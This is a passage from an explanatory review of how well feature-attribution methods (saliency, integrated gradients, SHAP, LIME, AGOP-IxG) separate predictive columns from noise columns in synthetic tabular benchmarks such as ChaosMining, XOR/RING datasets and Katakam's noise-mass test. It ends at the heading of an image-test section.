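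In the ChaosMining example y = x₀², Shi and colleagues found the network resilient to the noise columns and able to focus on the predictive one. The table has about 100 rows per column and almost exact labels. Under these conditions, the lower bound that Warmuth and colleagues proved for linear targets is only about one millionth, too small to notice. Their bound becomes important when rows are scarce or labels are noisy. This difference in conditions helps to reconcile ChaosMining with the theory that ordinary networks are vulnerable to irrelevant columns.

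No such formula predicts the effects of the five network settings. A wider or deeper network can represent a complicated formula more closely, but it also has more weights that can fit noise. Dropout can limit overfitting, but it can also make the formula harder to learn. The link between accuracy and attribution is more informative for these settings because changing them alters the model but not the data or the chance level.

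### Best at ranking, worst at estimating

The methods rank differently in the paper's appendix, where Shi and colleagues use the Uniform Score, an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, to measure how closely attribution scores match their true values. Integrated gradients came first, feature ablation second and saliency last. The eight settings otherwise had effects similar to those in the main results.

This comparison uses different true values for each method. For saliency, they are the exact slopes of the formula, which the researchers compute with symbolic mathematics software. For feature ablation, they are the changes in the formula's output when one feature is set to zero. For integrated gradients, the researchers divide the line from the baseline to the input into small steps and add up the changes due to each feature. The comparison leaves out DeepLIFT, which has no true values of this kind.

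The appendix therefore largely tests the network. Saliency correctly computes the trained network's slopes, and feature ablation correctly computes changes in its output, so any differences from the formula's values come from the network. These differences are what the previous section called model error, apart from a small approximation error for integrated gradients.

Training fits a network's outputs directly, but not its slopes. If a network has learned y = a² except for a small ripple, 0.01·sin(20a), its outputs are nearly right but its slopes can be wrong by up to 0.2. Integrated gradients averages the slope over a whole path, so most of the ripple cancels out. Its scores also have to add up to the difference between two outputs, which a well-trained network gets nearly right. A large error in the total is therefore unlikely, though individual scores can still be wrong if their errors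 cancel.

A method can estimate its own true values well and still rank the features badly. The example below uses the three-feature formula at a = 0.6, b = 0.1 and c = 0.5, with one noise column whose value is 0.9. The true values follow from the formula, but the returned scores are invented for illustration.

| Column | True slope | Saliency | True integrated gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
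| a | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.258 | 0.260 |
| b | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| c | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.152 |
| Noise | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

The average error is about 0.095 for saliency and 0.012 for integrated gradients. But saliency ranks all three predictive features above the noise column, while integrated gradients ranks the noise column above b. Integrated gradients estimates b's contribution almost exactly, but b is close to the baseline in this row and its true contribution is smaller than the noise column's score.

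The two results are therefore compatible, since the better method depends on the purpose. Saliency did better for choosing which columns to investigate, while integrated gradients did better for estimating how much each column contributed to a particular output. Integrated gradients will, however, score some predictive columns below noise.

### Two descriptions of the same columns

The paper's main text and appendix describe the distribution of the features differently. In the main text, each column is standard normal, with a variance of 1. In the appendix, the variance is 0.33 and any value beyond −1 or 1 is set to that limit, which puts about 8% of values exactly at the limits.

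The difference is large for formulas with high powers. One of the 15 has eight predictive features:

y = a + b²/2 + c³/3 + d⁴/4 + e⁵/5 + f⁶/6 + g⁷/7 + h⁸/8

With standard normal columns, h accounts for about 91% of the variance in y and a for about 0.003%, because a single large value of h becomes enormous when raised to the eighth power. With the limited columns, a accounts for about 83% and h for about 0.4%. These shares are calculated from the formula. A trained network could therefore make almost no use of a in the first case or of h in the second, but precision at k counts a and h equally in both.

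The results probably come from the columns limited to values between −1 and 1. Three of the formulas contain a tangent, which goes to infinity at about ±1.57, and about 12% of standard normal values lie beyond those points. Without these limits, the target would have such extreme values that an ordinary network could hardly learn it. With them, the tangent never exceeds 1.56.

If so, even a faultless attribution method cannot get a perfect precision score on some formulas. In the eight-feature formula, the true slope of h is below 0.0014 in half of all rows, while the slope of a is 1. In those rows, a noise column with only a tiny weight can outrank h. The benchmark counts this as an attribution failure, although h has practically no effect on the target there.

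### Curved formulas and the zero baseline

The shapes of the formulas also help saliency. Three of the six one-feature formulas are flat at zero, the baseline, and get steeper on either side. For y = a², the slope at a = 0.3, which saliency uses, is 0.6, but the average slope between 0 and 0.3 is 0.3. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation all multiply that average by the value of a, which gives 0.09.

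The table gives estimates of the size of this effect for a network that has learned the formula exactly but also puts small linear weights on 100 noise columns. The estimates assume that these weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and that the features match the appendix's description.

| Formula | Noise ranked first by saliency | Noise ranked first by the other three methods |
|---|---|---|
| y = a | almost never | about 14% of rows |
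| y = a² | about 10% of rows | about 42% of rows |

Replacing the straight line with a parabola triples the failure rate of the other three methods, although the noise weights are the same. Saliency also starts to fail in rows where a is close to the bottom of the curve. Its lead in ChaosMining may therefore be partly specific to formulas that are flat near zero.

A different baseline would change the comparison. With a baseline of −1, the score for a² would be a² − 1, which is furthest from zero in the middle of the range, where a baseline of zero gives a score of zero. Shi and colleagues used a baseline of zero in every experiment, so their results can't show how much of saliency's advantage would remain with a different one.

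The design favours feature ablation because the columns are independent and centred on zero, so replacing one value with zero always produces a plausible row. Feature ablation might do worse on real tables, where columns are often correlated or not centred on zero.

### Does better prediction cause better attribution?

We have good reason to expect accuracy and attribution quality to be linked. In linear regression, a model that fits the formula badly has larger prediction errors and larger weights on noise. Similarly, an attribution method can't identify the predictive features from a network that has learned nothing about them.

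But the experiments don't isolate accuracy as the cause. When Shi and colleagues change the number of rows, they change both the network's accuracy and its noise weights, and the change in noise weights alone could explain the improvement in attribution. Comparisons between formulas have a similar problem, because a formula with ten features is harder to learn than y = a and also has more features to miss.

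Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct ranking. In the linear example with 1,000 rows, saliency almost always ranked the right column first, even though the model predicted slightly worse than always guessing the average would have. Saliency can also rank the columns wrongly when a network predicts almost perfectly, if the network's output oscillates slightly but rapidly as a noise column changes.

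A more direct test would compare networks with equal accuracy but different weights on the noise columns. Researchers could produce such pairs by penalising the first-layer weights in one network and adjusting the training of the other until their errors matched. If the attributions still differed, accuracy alone would not explain their quality. Until someone runs such a test, good accuracy is only weak evidence that a network's attributions are right, though poor accuracy is a sound reason to distrust them.

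### SHAP and correlated features

Shi and colleagues did not test SHAP or LIME and leave both for future work. SHAP would probably share some of the weaknesses of the value-multiplied methods. For y = a² with the limited columns, the SHAP score of a is zero near a = ±0.53, where a² equals its average, instead of at a = 0. Noise would therefore still outrank the predictive feature in many rows, though not the same rows as with the value-multiplied methods.

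Katakam's later benchmark (2026) tested SHAP in an easier setting, with at most 15 noise columns per table. SHAP had the largest advantage over chance on a linear task, where its precision at k was 0.80, compared with 0.25 for chance. It scored 0.52 on a sparse task, where chance was also 0.25, and 0.48 on a task with interactions, where chance was 0.30. These figures can't be compared directly with ChaosMining's because the tasks, chance levels and networks all differ.

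Independent columns are a more serious limitation for anyone applying the results to real tables. Suppose a formula uses a person's income but not their rent, and the two are strongly correlated. A network can then predict well by using some of each. Rent carries information about the target, so it isn't a noise feature, but a benchmark that takes its ground truth from the formula would count any attribution to rent as an error. ChaosMining avoids this problem by drawing every column independently, which makes the ground truth clear but leaves out a common cause of misleading attributions.

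A recent conference abstract suggests that this omission matters. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five explanation methods on synthetic data with known explanations and report that correlation between features affected explanation quality more than the choice of method did. Under high correlation, MAPLE, which fits local linear models with the help of decision trees, did better than methods based on Shapley values. Performance also fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. The abstract gives no figures, so it is weak evidence about the size of these effects. Still, it is a reason not to assume that saliency's lead on independent columns will carry over to correlated ones.

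## Tabular test: ring and XOR patterns among up to 2,048 features

A feature can help determine a target without being associated with it on its own. Suppose a point is positive when exactly one of its two coordinates is above 0.5. The two coordinates together determine the class, but either one alone predicts it no better than chance. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR), and any method that looks for predictive features one at a time will miss it.

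*How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2023) tests attribution methods on XOR and related patterns. Its main datasets have 1,000 rows and two to six predictive features, plus enough random columns, or decoys, to bring the total to as many as 2,048. The largest tables therefore have about two columns per row, whereas ChaosMining's default has about 100 rows per column. The figures below come from the April 2023 preprint; *Scientific Reports* published a later version in 2024.

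### Five datasets

In the first four datasets, every feature is uniform between 0 and 1 and half the points are positive. Predictive features and decoys have the same variance, so a method can't use it to tell them apart.

| Dataset | Predictive features | Rule for a positive point |
|---|---|---|
| RING | 2 | (x₀, x₁) lies between 0.235 and 0.465 from the centre of the square |
| XOR | 2 | (x₀ − 0.5)(0.5 − x₁) ≥ 0 |
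| RING+XOR | 4 | (x₀, x₁) lies in a narrower ring, or (x₂ − 0.5)(0.5 − x₃) ≥ 0.0337 |
| RING+XOR+SUM | 6 | a still narrower ring, or a stricter XOR rule, or x₄ + x₅ + random error ≥ 1.4074 |

The fifth dataset, DAG, comes from a network of normally distributed variables that influence one another. Seven features cause the target, directly or through other features. Another 74 correlate with it only indirectly, for example through a shared cause.

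### What a single feature reveals

In the XOR dataset, a point with x₀ = 0.9 is positive if x₁ is below 0.5, which happens half the time. Points with any other value of x₀ are also positive half the time, so x₀ alone carries no information about the class, linear or otherwise. Anyone who tested the columns separately would classify both x₀ and x₁ as noise.

The ring is easier than XOR. A point can't be in the ring if x₀ is within 0.035 of either edge. About 80% of points are positive at x₀ = 0.265, and about 46% are at x₀ = 0.5. The correlation between x₀ and the class is zero because the ring is symmetric, but a method that bins the values of x₀ will detect this variation.

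The XOR features in the two combined datasets are also easier to find than they look. With a threshold of 0.0337, a point with x₂ close to 0.5 can't satisfy the XOR rule, so by the formulas about 31% of points with x₂ at the centre are positive, compared with about 61% at the edges. Plain XOR is therefore the only one of the four uniform datasets whose predictive features are useless individually.

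### Why the search is hard

Among 2,048 features there are about 2.1 million pairs, and a program written to find an XOR pattern could check them all. The right pair would match the class in all 1,000 rows, while the best wrong pair would match in only about 58%. Even 30 rows would almost always be enough to single out the right pair. The data contain more than enough information to identify the pair, but ordinary learning algorithms don't search through all the pairs.

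Decision trees show the difficulty most clearly. A standard tree is greedy, meaning it picks each split for its immediate benefit. On XOR data, no first split has any benefit except by chance, so nothing guides the tree to x₀, even though x₁ becomes perfectly informative after a split on x₀. Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024) proved in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* that for binary features, greedy trees and forests need a number of rows that grows exponentially with the number of features. For the best-fitting tree, that number would grow only logarithmically, but finding the tree takes too much computation.

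A tree two levels deep can represent XOR exactly, and an algorithm that looks one split ahead can find that tree, as *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) illustrates. In the XOR experiment of *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025), the accuracy of greedy forests had already dropped slightly at 20 binary features.

Neural networks are more likely to learn the XOR pattern. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Glasgow that a two-layer network trained on small batches can learn it from a number of rows roughly proportional to the number of features.

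### From local scores to one ranking

Passemiers and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 16 units. To limit overfitting, they penalised squared weights, added slight random noise to the inputs and stopped training when the error on a held-out 20% of the training rows had not improved for five passes over the data.

They repeated the procedure six times, each time holding out a different sixth of the rows. They trained the network on about 667 of the remaining rows and computed attributions on the 167 or so held-out rows. With 2,048 features, the first layer alone has 32,768 weights.

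Attribution methods score features separately for each row, so the researchers averaged the absolute scores over the held-out rows to get one ranking of the features. They measured precision at p, where p is the number of predictive features, and the share of those features that appeared in the top 2p. They shuffled the columns for each repetition in case a method favoured certain positions.

Two of the attribution methods are new to this report. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of a row (50 in this test). Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which features could be added.

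For comparison, the researchers trained random forests of 500 trees and ranked features by how much their splits separated the classes. They also applied TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees, to the forests. mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) selects features without a predictive model, favouring those that are individually informative about the class and don't duplicate one another. LassoNet is a neural network with a penalty that removes whole input features during training.

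### Results by dataset

The table gives the share of predictive features in the top p, averaged over all table sizes. The chance levels, calculated from these sizes, are high because the average includes tables with few or no decoys. For example, every ranking scores 100% when a table has only the two predictive features.

| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% |
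| Saliency | 25.8% | 53.8% | 35.0% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.2% | 53.0% | 35.4% | 55.3% |
| DeepLIFT | 24.2% | 53.0% | 34.6% | 55.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 25.8% | 53.8% | 36.2% | 56.1% |
| Feature ablation | 25.0% | 54.5% | 34.2% | 56.1% |
| Shapley sampling | 23.5% | 52.3% | 35.4% | 55.3% |
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |
| TreeSHAP | 100% | 40.2% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| mRMR | 100% | 12.5% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
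| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |

Passemiers and colleagues report that on RING, with more than 32 features, the ROC-AUC of every model except the random forest approached 50%, the level of random guessing. The network had therefore failed to learn the pattern before any attribution method was applied to it. The random forest, TreeSHAP and mRMR found both predictive features even among 2,048.

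The network's weakness on RING may come from the shape of the pattern. The product of the two XOR features, measured from the centre of the square, has an absolute correlation of 0.75 with the class, so a network that learns this simple function has learned most of the pattern. The corresponding function for the ring, the squared distance from the centre, has a correlation of only 0.30, because points both inside and outside the ring are negative. These correlations follow from the formulas, but the explanation is a conjecture.

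On XOR, the order reversed, and the network's attributions did better than mRMR. mRMR did no better than chance, as expected of a method that begins with individual features. The network's attributions averaged 52% to 55% across 11 table sizes. A method that found both features in every table of up to 64 columns, and neither in any larger table, would have a similar average of 6/11, or 54.5%. This is consistent with the researchers' remark that most methods deteriorated drastically from 128 features.

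LassoNet's 81.8% equals 9/11, which would correspond to perfect rankings up to 512 features. Its ROC-AUC was above 90% for every size up to 512. So 1,000 rows were enough for a neural network to learn XOR among hundreds of decoys, and the plain network's failure from 128 features onward can't be due to sample size alone.

The RING+XOR results fit the earlier point about the threshold. If mRMR had found only the two ring features and guessed the rest, it would have averaged about 58%. It averaged 81.7%, so it often found the XOR features too.

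No model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.85 on RING+XOR+SUM, even without decoys, partly because the sum rule includes random error. Passemiers and colleagues suggest that each model picked up the features easiest for it: XOR for networks, the ring for trees and mRMR, and the sum for most models. They warn that when a dataset contains both additive and joint effects, only the additive ones may be visible unless there are many more rows than features.

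On DAG, saliency, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad each placed an average of one of the seven causal features in the top seven. Feature ablation averaged 1.3 and TreeSHAP two. The random forest predicted only moderately well, with a ROC-AUC of 75%. Counting all 81 associated features as correct didn't help much, since TreeSHAP, the best method, placed only about 11 of them in its top 81. The causal version of this test is also unfair to attribution methods, because training a model to predict doesn't favor a cause over a correlated feature that predicts equally well.

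### Did the network or the explanation fail?

On each of the four uniform datasets, the six network attribution methods in the table score within 2.3 percentage points of one another. Their formulas are quite different, so if the methods themselves had caused the failures, the gaps would probably be larger. The failures more likely come from the network that all six methods explain.

The lead saliency had in ChaosMining also disappeared here, probably because these scores are averages over many rows. This suggests that saliency's advantage is mostly in explaining single rows.

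The random forests show explanation error more clearly. On XOR, ranking features by their splits gave 54.5%, while TreeSHAP gave 40.2% for the same kind of forest. This 14-point difference between explanation methods is far larger than the differences among the network methods.

Precision can also miss errors in the importance scores, because it ignores how credit is divided among features. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) tested explanations of tree-based models on XOR data, where the two features are equally important. SHAP consistently gave one feature more credit than the other. LIME treated them about equally, but in a related test it gave too much importance to an irrelevant feature. Both methods could make these errors and still achieve perfect precision at 2.

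### Training rows or held-out rows

Passemiers and colleagues compared attributions computed on training rows, on held-out rows, and on held-out rows with bootstrapping, in which they retrained the network on ten random samples of the training data and averaged the scores. They report the results only in a chart, and write in the heading above it that bootstrapping influenced the quality of the scores.

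Scores on training and held-out rows probably don't differ much, because the same network produces both, and any weight it has put on a decoy affects new rows too. In a linear model with standardised columns, the two rankings would agree except for sampling variation. A nonlinear network could still behave differently around points it has memorised, so held-out rows are safer.

Bootstrapping has a better theoretical case, because a decoy that gets a large weight by accident in one network may get a small one in the next, while a predictive feature should get a large weight in most of them. In the earlier linear example, averaging the absolute weights of ten models trained on independent datasets would reduce the largest noise weight from 2.75 standard deviations to about 1.3. Bootstrapping would help less, because its samples come from the same rows and many of the accidents recur.

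### How far the conclusion reaches

Passemiers and colleagues conclude that when a few jointly predictive features are hidden among many decoys, interpretation methods for neural networks are "still far from being reliable". This is fair as a judgment of the whole procedure of training a small network on 1,000 rows and using its attributions to select features. Wide biomedical tables often have even fewer rows, and when the researchers cut the sample to 500 or 250, trees, mRMR and LassoNet still did better than this procedure.

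This is weaker evidence about the attribution methods, because all their results come from one architecture and the researchers think it highly probable that some of their networks underfit or overfit the data. Early stopping may have worsened the underfitting on XOR. Tan and colleagues describe flat regions where training on such patterns can stall, and five passes over 667 rows are only about 55 updates. If a network needed longer to find the pair, training would have ended too soon.

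In a later test, the network did learn the pattern. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) used 500 rows of binary data with two XOR features among 50, and its network was 99.9% accurate. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, feature ablation and a gradient-based version of SHAP all ranked the two XOR features first in all 11 repetitions. The full ranking was almost unrelated from one repetition to the next, which suggests that the scores of the 48 decoys were largely due to chance.

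This agrees with the 2023 results, in which the network's attributions also seem to have worked with up to 64 features. It doesn't show that they would work with 128 or more, where the earlier failures began. Binary features make the task easier, because the network doesn't have to learn where to divide each feature's range.

Suwa and colleagues also tested a table with 3,000 rows and 100 features, 30 of them informative. The existing attribution methods reached a precision of 0.96 to 0.99, compared with 0.30 for chance. Kernel SHAP scored 0.966 when applied to TabPFN on the same data. With 70 noise columns, this is a harder test of TabPFN's SHAP values than Hu and Ghelichi's six-column test, but it measures only the ranking of features, not the total attribution given to the noise columns.

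For feature selection, methods that choose features during training may still be better than attribution methods. *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection* compared the two approaches on simulations and on genetic and other molecular data. GRACES and EAR-FS, which both select features during training, performed best. The paper recommends attribution methods such as DeepLIFT and LIME mainly for auditing a trained model.

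## Tabular test: how much SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME give to noise columns

An applicant who asks why a model refused a loan will probably read the attribution scores as shares of that decision, so the total attribution on noise columns matters as well as the ranking. Katakam's May 2026 benchmark measures this total as noise mass.

Each table has 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. For each row, a formula gives every class a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after random error is added.

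| Task | Scores of the three classes | Noise columns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | three different weighted sums of x₀ to x₄ | 15 |
| Sparse | sin(x₀) + x₁²;  x₂x₃ + x₄;  cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃² | 15 |
| Interaction | x₀x₁ + x₂;  x₃x₄ + x₅;  x₀x₃ + x₁x₄ | 14 |

Katakam trained a network with four hidden layers on 4,000 of the rows and explained its correct predictions on the other 1,000. He ran each task four times, with a new table and a new network each time, and averaged the results.

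### Noise mass on the three tasks

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAP | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| LIME | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Input times gradient | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
| AGOP-IxG (Katakam's method) | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |

Every method did better than chance on every task, but the margin shrank as the formulas became more complicated. On the linear task, SHAP gave each noise column about 1% of the attribution and each predictive column about 17%. On the interaction task, it gave each noise column about 3.5% and each predictive column about 8.4%, so almost half of the attribution in a typical SHAP explanation went to columns with no effect on the label.

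LIME deteriorated the most. It nearly matched SHAP on the linear task, where a straight line is the right shape, but its noise mass on the interaction task was 90% of the chance level. Sampling error may explain part of this, because LIME used only 1,000 altered copies of each row. Katakam didn't repeat the test with more copies, so his results can't separate sampling error from the error of fitting a straight line to a curve.

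SHAP had a lower noise mass than integrated gradients on all three tasks, possibly because it compared each row with 200 training rows, while integrated gradients followed a single path from the mean. Averaging over many comparisons could cancel some of the network's irregular responses to noise columns.

### How much of this comes from the networks

Katakam's ground truth multiplies the slope of the true class score by the feature's distance from its mean. Input times gradient applies the same formula to the trained network instead of the generator, so it has no explanation error by this standard. Its noise mass of 0.30 to 0.54 therefore measures how strongly the trained networks respond to the noise columns.

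The networks were badly overfitted, reaching 100% accuracy on training labels that contain random error. If the columns are normally distributed, that error changes the label in about 12% of the interaction task's rows, or roughly 480 of the 4,000 training rows. (This and the next two estimates are calculated from the formulas, not taken from the paper.) The true formula can't reproduce the changed labels, so the network had to memorise them, and noise columns make it easier to tell individual rows apart.

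Label noise limits accuracy on this task to about 88%, the share of labels the true formula would get right. Katakam treats the network's test accuracy of 84% as this ceiling, but the network fell short of it, as one would expect from overfitting. On the linear task, a linear model (multinomial logistic regression) would have a noise mass of roughly 5%, compared with 30% for input times gradient on the network.

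A network trained for fewer passes might therefore have a much lower noise mass under every method. Katakam used a single training recipe, so his figures are best read as results for overfitted networks. People deploy such networks, but SHAP's noise mass of 0.496 may not hold for networks trained differently.

### The AGOP-IxG filter

AGOP-IxG, the method that Katakam proposes, tries to reduce the response to noise after training. AGOP stands for average gradient outer product and IxG for input times gradient. For each training row i, the method computes gᵢ, the list of slopes of the predicted class's score with respect to the 20 features. It then averages the products of these slopes:

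M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

M is a 20 × 20 matrix. Its diagonal entries are the features' average squared slopes, and its other entries show whether the slopes of two features tend to be large together. The eigenvectors of M are perpendicular directions, each a weighted combination of the features. Each eigenvalue is the network's average squared slope along its eigenvector, so the network responds strongly across the training data to combinations with large eigenvalues.

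The method drops every direction whose eigenvalue is below 1% of the largest one and rebuilds the matrix from the K directions that remain. For a new row with slopes g, the score of feature i is

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (g M_K)ᵢ

This is input times gradient with filtered slopes. The filter projects the slopes onto the main directions and multiplies each component by its eigenvalue. A direction with a tenth of the largest eigenvalue therefore keeps only a tenth of its relative weight, even though the projection retains it.

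Compared with plain input times gradient, the filter reduced noise mass by 78% on the linear task, 47% on the sparse task and 25% on the interaction task. The filter explained a test set in at most 0.1 seconds, while SHAP took 33 seconds. The filter needs only one gradient calculation per row once the matrix is ready.

Katakam attributes the low noise mass to the removal of weak directions. This explanation fits the linear task, where only two of the 20 directions remained. But on the interaction task 19 of the 20 remained, so most of the improvement there must come from the scaling by eigenvalues.

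Scaling can lower noise mass without adding any information about which features matter. Suppose five predictive columns each have a slope of 1, 15 noise columns each have a slope of 0.2, and every feature is one unit above its baseline. Input times gradient then has a noise mass of 3/8, or 37.5%. If these slopes are typical and M has no entries off the diagonal, the filter multiplies the predictive scores by 1 and the noise scores by 0.04. This has the same effect as cubing the original scores, and it lowers each noise column's score to 0.008 and noise mass to 2.3%.

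The scaling also distorts the shares of the predictive columns. In the same example, a predictive column with a slope of 0.5 would get an eighth, instead of half, of the score of a column with a slope of 1. SHAP doesn't have this problem, because its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

The filter does more than sharpen the scores, since it also improved the ranking over plain input times gradient on all three tasks, which sharpening each row's scores separately could not have done. But on the sparse task, AGOP-IxG and SHAP ranked the features about equally well, so sharpening could explain most of the gap in noise mass there. Katakam did not apply the same sharpening to SHAP's scores, which would have made the comparison fairer.

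The improvement also depends on the same features mattering from row to row. *AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026) tested a related filter on small images in which the signal covered 6.25% of the pixels. When a shape stayed in one place, the filter raised the share of attribution on it from 0.30 to 0.46. When the shape moved around, the share rose only from 0.35 to 0.36, while integrated gradients reached 0.78. Tables are closer to the fixed-shape case because each column has the same meaning in every row. But the filter could still shrink the score of a column that matters only for a few unusual applicants.

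Filtering could also hide a real fault. If a network relied on an irrelevant column for one applicant but rarely for others, the column's average squared slope would be small, and so would its filtered score. The explanation would then understate the column's effect on that applicant's decision. Plain input times gradient would at least show the network's local response to the column.

*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) gives some independent support for averaging gradients over the training data, though not for this particular filter. Its method multiplies the square root of M by the input's distance from the mean. For a convolutional network's forecasts of an extreme El Niño, the method's explanations of similar inputs had an average overlap of 0.86, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.55 for a gradient-based version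 of SHAP and 0.44 for integrated gradients. The study had no added noise columns, so it shows that such explanations can be stable but does not measure their noise mass.

No independent test of AGOP-IxG seems to have appeared. Katakam designed both the method and the benchmark, and ran four repetitions of the comparison without a formal significance test. The differences in noise mass are large relative to the variation between repetitions, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the advantage would hold on networks that had not memorised their labels.

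### Ties in the ground truth

Precision at k is low on the nonlinear tasks, where the ground truth makes a high value hard to reach. On the sparse task, Katakam compares the method's top five features with the five features that have the highest true scores. The first class's score uses only x₀ and x₁, and the other two classes' scores use three features each, so the remaining places in the true top five go to features tied at zero.

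Katakam gives no rule for breaking these ties. If they are broken at random, a method that ranks every relevant feature first would get an average precision of only 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the class. The linear task doesn't have this problem, because every class uses all five predictive features.

| Precision at k | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
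| Flawless ranking, random ties | 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.895 | 0.514 | 0.521 |
| LIME | 0.915 | 0.423 | 0.367 |
| SHAP | 0.801 | 0.515 | 0.478 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.685 | 0.441 | 0.463 |
| Input times gradient | 0.643 | 0.440 | 0.467 |

SHAP's precision of 0.515 on the sparse task may therefore be close to the best possible, although it is only about twice the chance level. LIME had the highest precision on the linear task, even though its noise mass was more than twice that of AGOP-IxG. This can happen because small scores on noise columns can add up without any of those columns reaching the top five. AGOP-IxG had a slightly higher rank correlation across all 20 features than LIME (0.707 versus 0.696).

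The ground truth also assumes that a network learns each class's score separately. But training determines only the differences between the scores, because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A network's score for the first class of the sparse task can therefore depend on x₂, x₃ and x₄, which determine the second class's score. The benchmark would count attribution to those features as an error, even though the attribution would be correct for that network.

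This affects noise mass less, because the 14 or 15 pure noise columns have a true score of zero for every class. But Katakam defines noise features as those whose true attribution is zero, which could also include predictive columns that a given class doesn't use. If his calculation includes them, the chance level would be 0.85 to 0.90 on the sparse task and 0.80 to 0.85 on the interaction task. The pure noise columns would then have received less attribution than the first table suggests.

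### Certain and uncertain predictions

Katakam averaged over all correctly classified rows, regardless of how uncertain the model was about each one. In *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026) asked whether noise columns receive more attribution when the model is uncertain. They focused on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and would remain even with more data.

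They estimated epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within a group of models:

U(x) = variance, across the models, of the predicted probability of a class

In a random forest, the models are the individual trees. If half the trees give a probability of 0.9 and half give 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.16. If every tree gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5, the average is the same but the variance is zero. For logistic regression, Mikriukov and colleagues retrained the model on 20 random resamples of the data.

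They then added columns of Gaussian noise to real tables and retrained the models. They added one to ten noise columns per original column for random forests, and one to three for logistic regression. At the highest ratio, a table of wine measurements with 11 original columns gets 110 noise columns. They computed SHAP scores for the 50 test rows with the lowest uncertainty, the 50 with the highest and 50 random rows.

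Mikriukov and colleagues measure signal mass, the share of absolute SHAP attribution on the original columns. Random scores would give 0.50 at a 1:1 ratio of noise to original columns and 0.09 at 10:1. Rows with low uncertainty consistently had higher signal mass than rows with high uncertainty, and the random rows fell in between. The paper shows these shares only in a bar chart, so the direction of the effect is clear but its exact size is hard to state.

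They give numbers for a related stability test. They added random noise to 500 test rows, at ten levels of up to 0.2 standard deviations, and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in a similar order. They counted an explanation as stable if its rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with the original was at least 0.7. The table shows the results for random forests. Its second column is calculated from their published precision and recall.

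| Dataset | Stable among all rows | Stable among the more certain half | Relative spread of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 0.50 |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 1.57 |
| Rice | 88% | 100% | 1.44 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the uncertainty divided by its mean. On the bean and rice data, the forest was far more uncertain about some rows than others, and discarding the more uncertain half of the rows removed nearly all the unstable explanations. On the wine data, where the labels come from subjective ratings, uncertainty varied less and predicted unstable explanations less well. For LIME explanations of a neural network trained on that data, discarding the uncertain half lowered the average correlation from 0.747 to 0.725.

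Stability is weaker evidence than signal mass, because an explanation can be stable and wrong. If a network puts a large fixed weight on a noise column, that column will score high every time. The result for added noise columns is more relevant here because it directly measures where the attribution goes.

But the cleaner explanations may come from extreme feature values rather than low uncertainty. Predictions tend to be certain when the predictive features have extreme values, and SHAP gives extreme values larger scores. In the earlier linear example with 1,000 rows and 100 noise columns, the predictive column would receive about 22% of the attribution in a row where its value is 2 and about 3% where its value is 0.2, even though the fitted weights are the same. Comparing certain and uncertain rows at the same distance from the decision boundary would help to show whether low uncertainty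 has an effect of its own.

The forest's uncertainty measure is similarly ambiguous. Deep trees often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the variance across such trees is nearly p(1 − p), where p is the forest's average probability. This variance is largest when p is 0.5, whether the trees disagree because of scarce data or random labels. With such trees, the forest's ordinary class probability would identify almost the same rows as the epistemic measure.

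Other work links uncertainty to poorer explanations. *Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* found that explanations were much worse for rows unlike the training data, and sometimes arbitrary when candidate models disagreed. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) proposes rejecting explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high. Neither result shows that low uncertainty guarantees a correct explanation.

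As noise columns are added, SHAP explanations hold up best for predictions on which an ensemble's members agree. The confidence of a single overfitted network is a poor substitute for that agreement. Katakam's networks had an average confidence of about 0.99 when they were right and about 0.94 when they were wrong.

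## Image test: small photographs placed on noisy backgrounds

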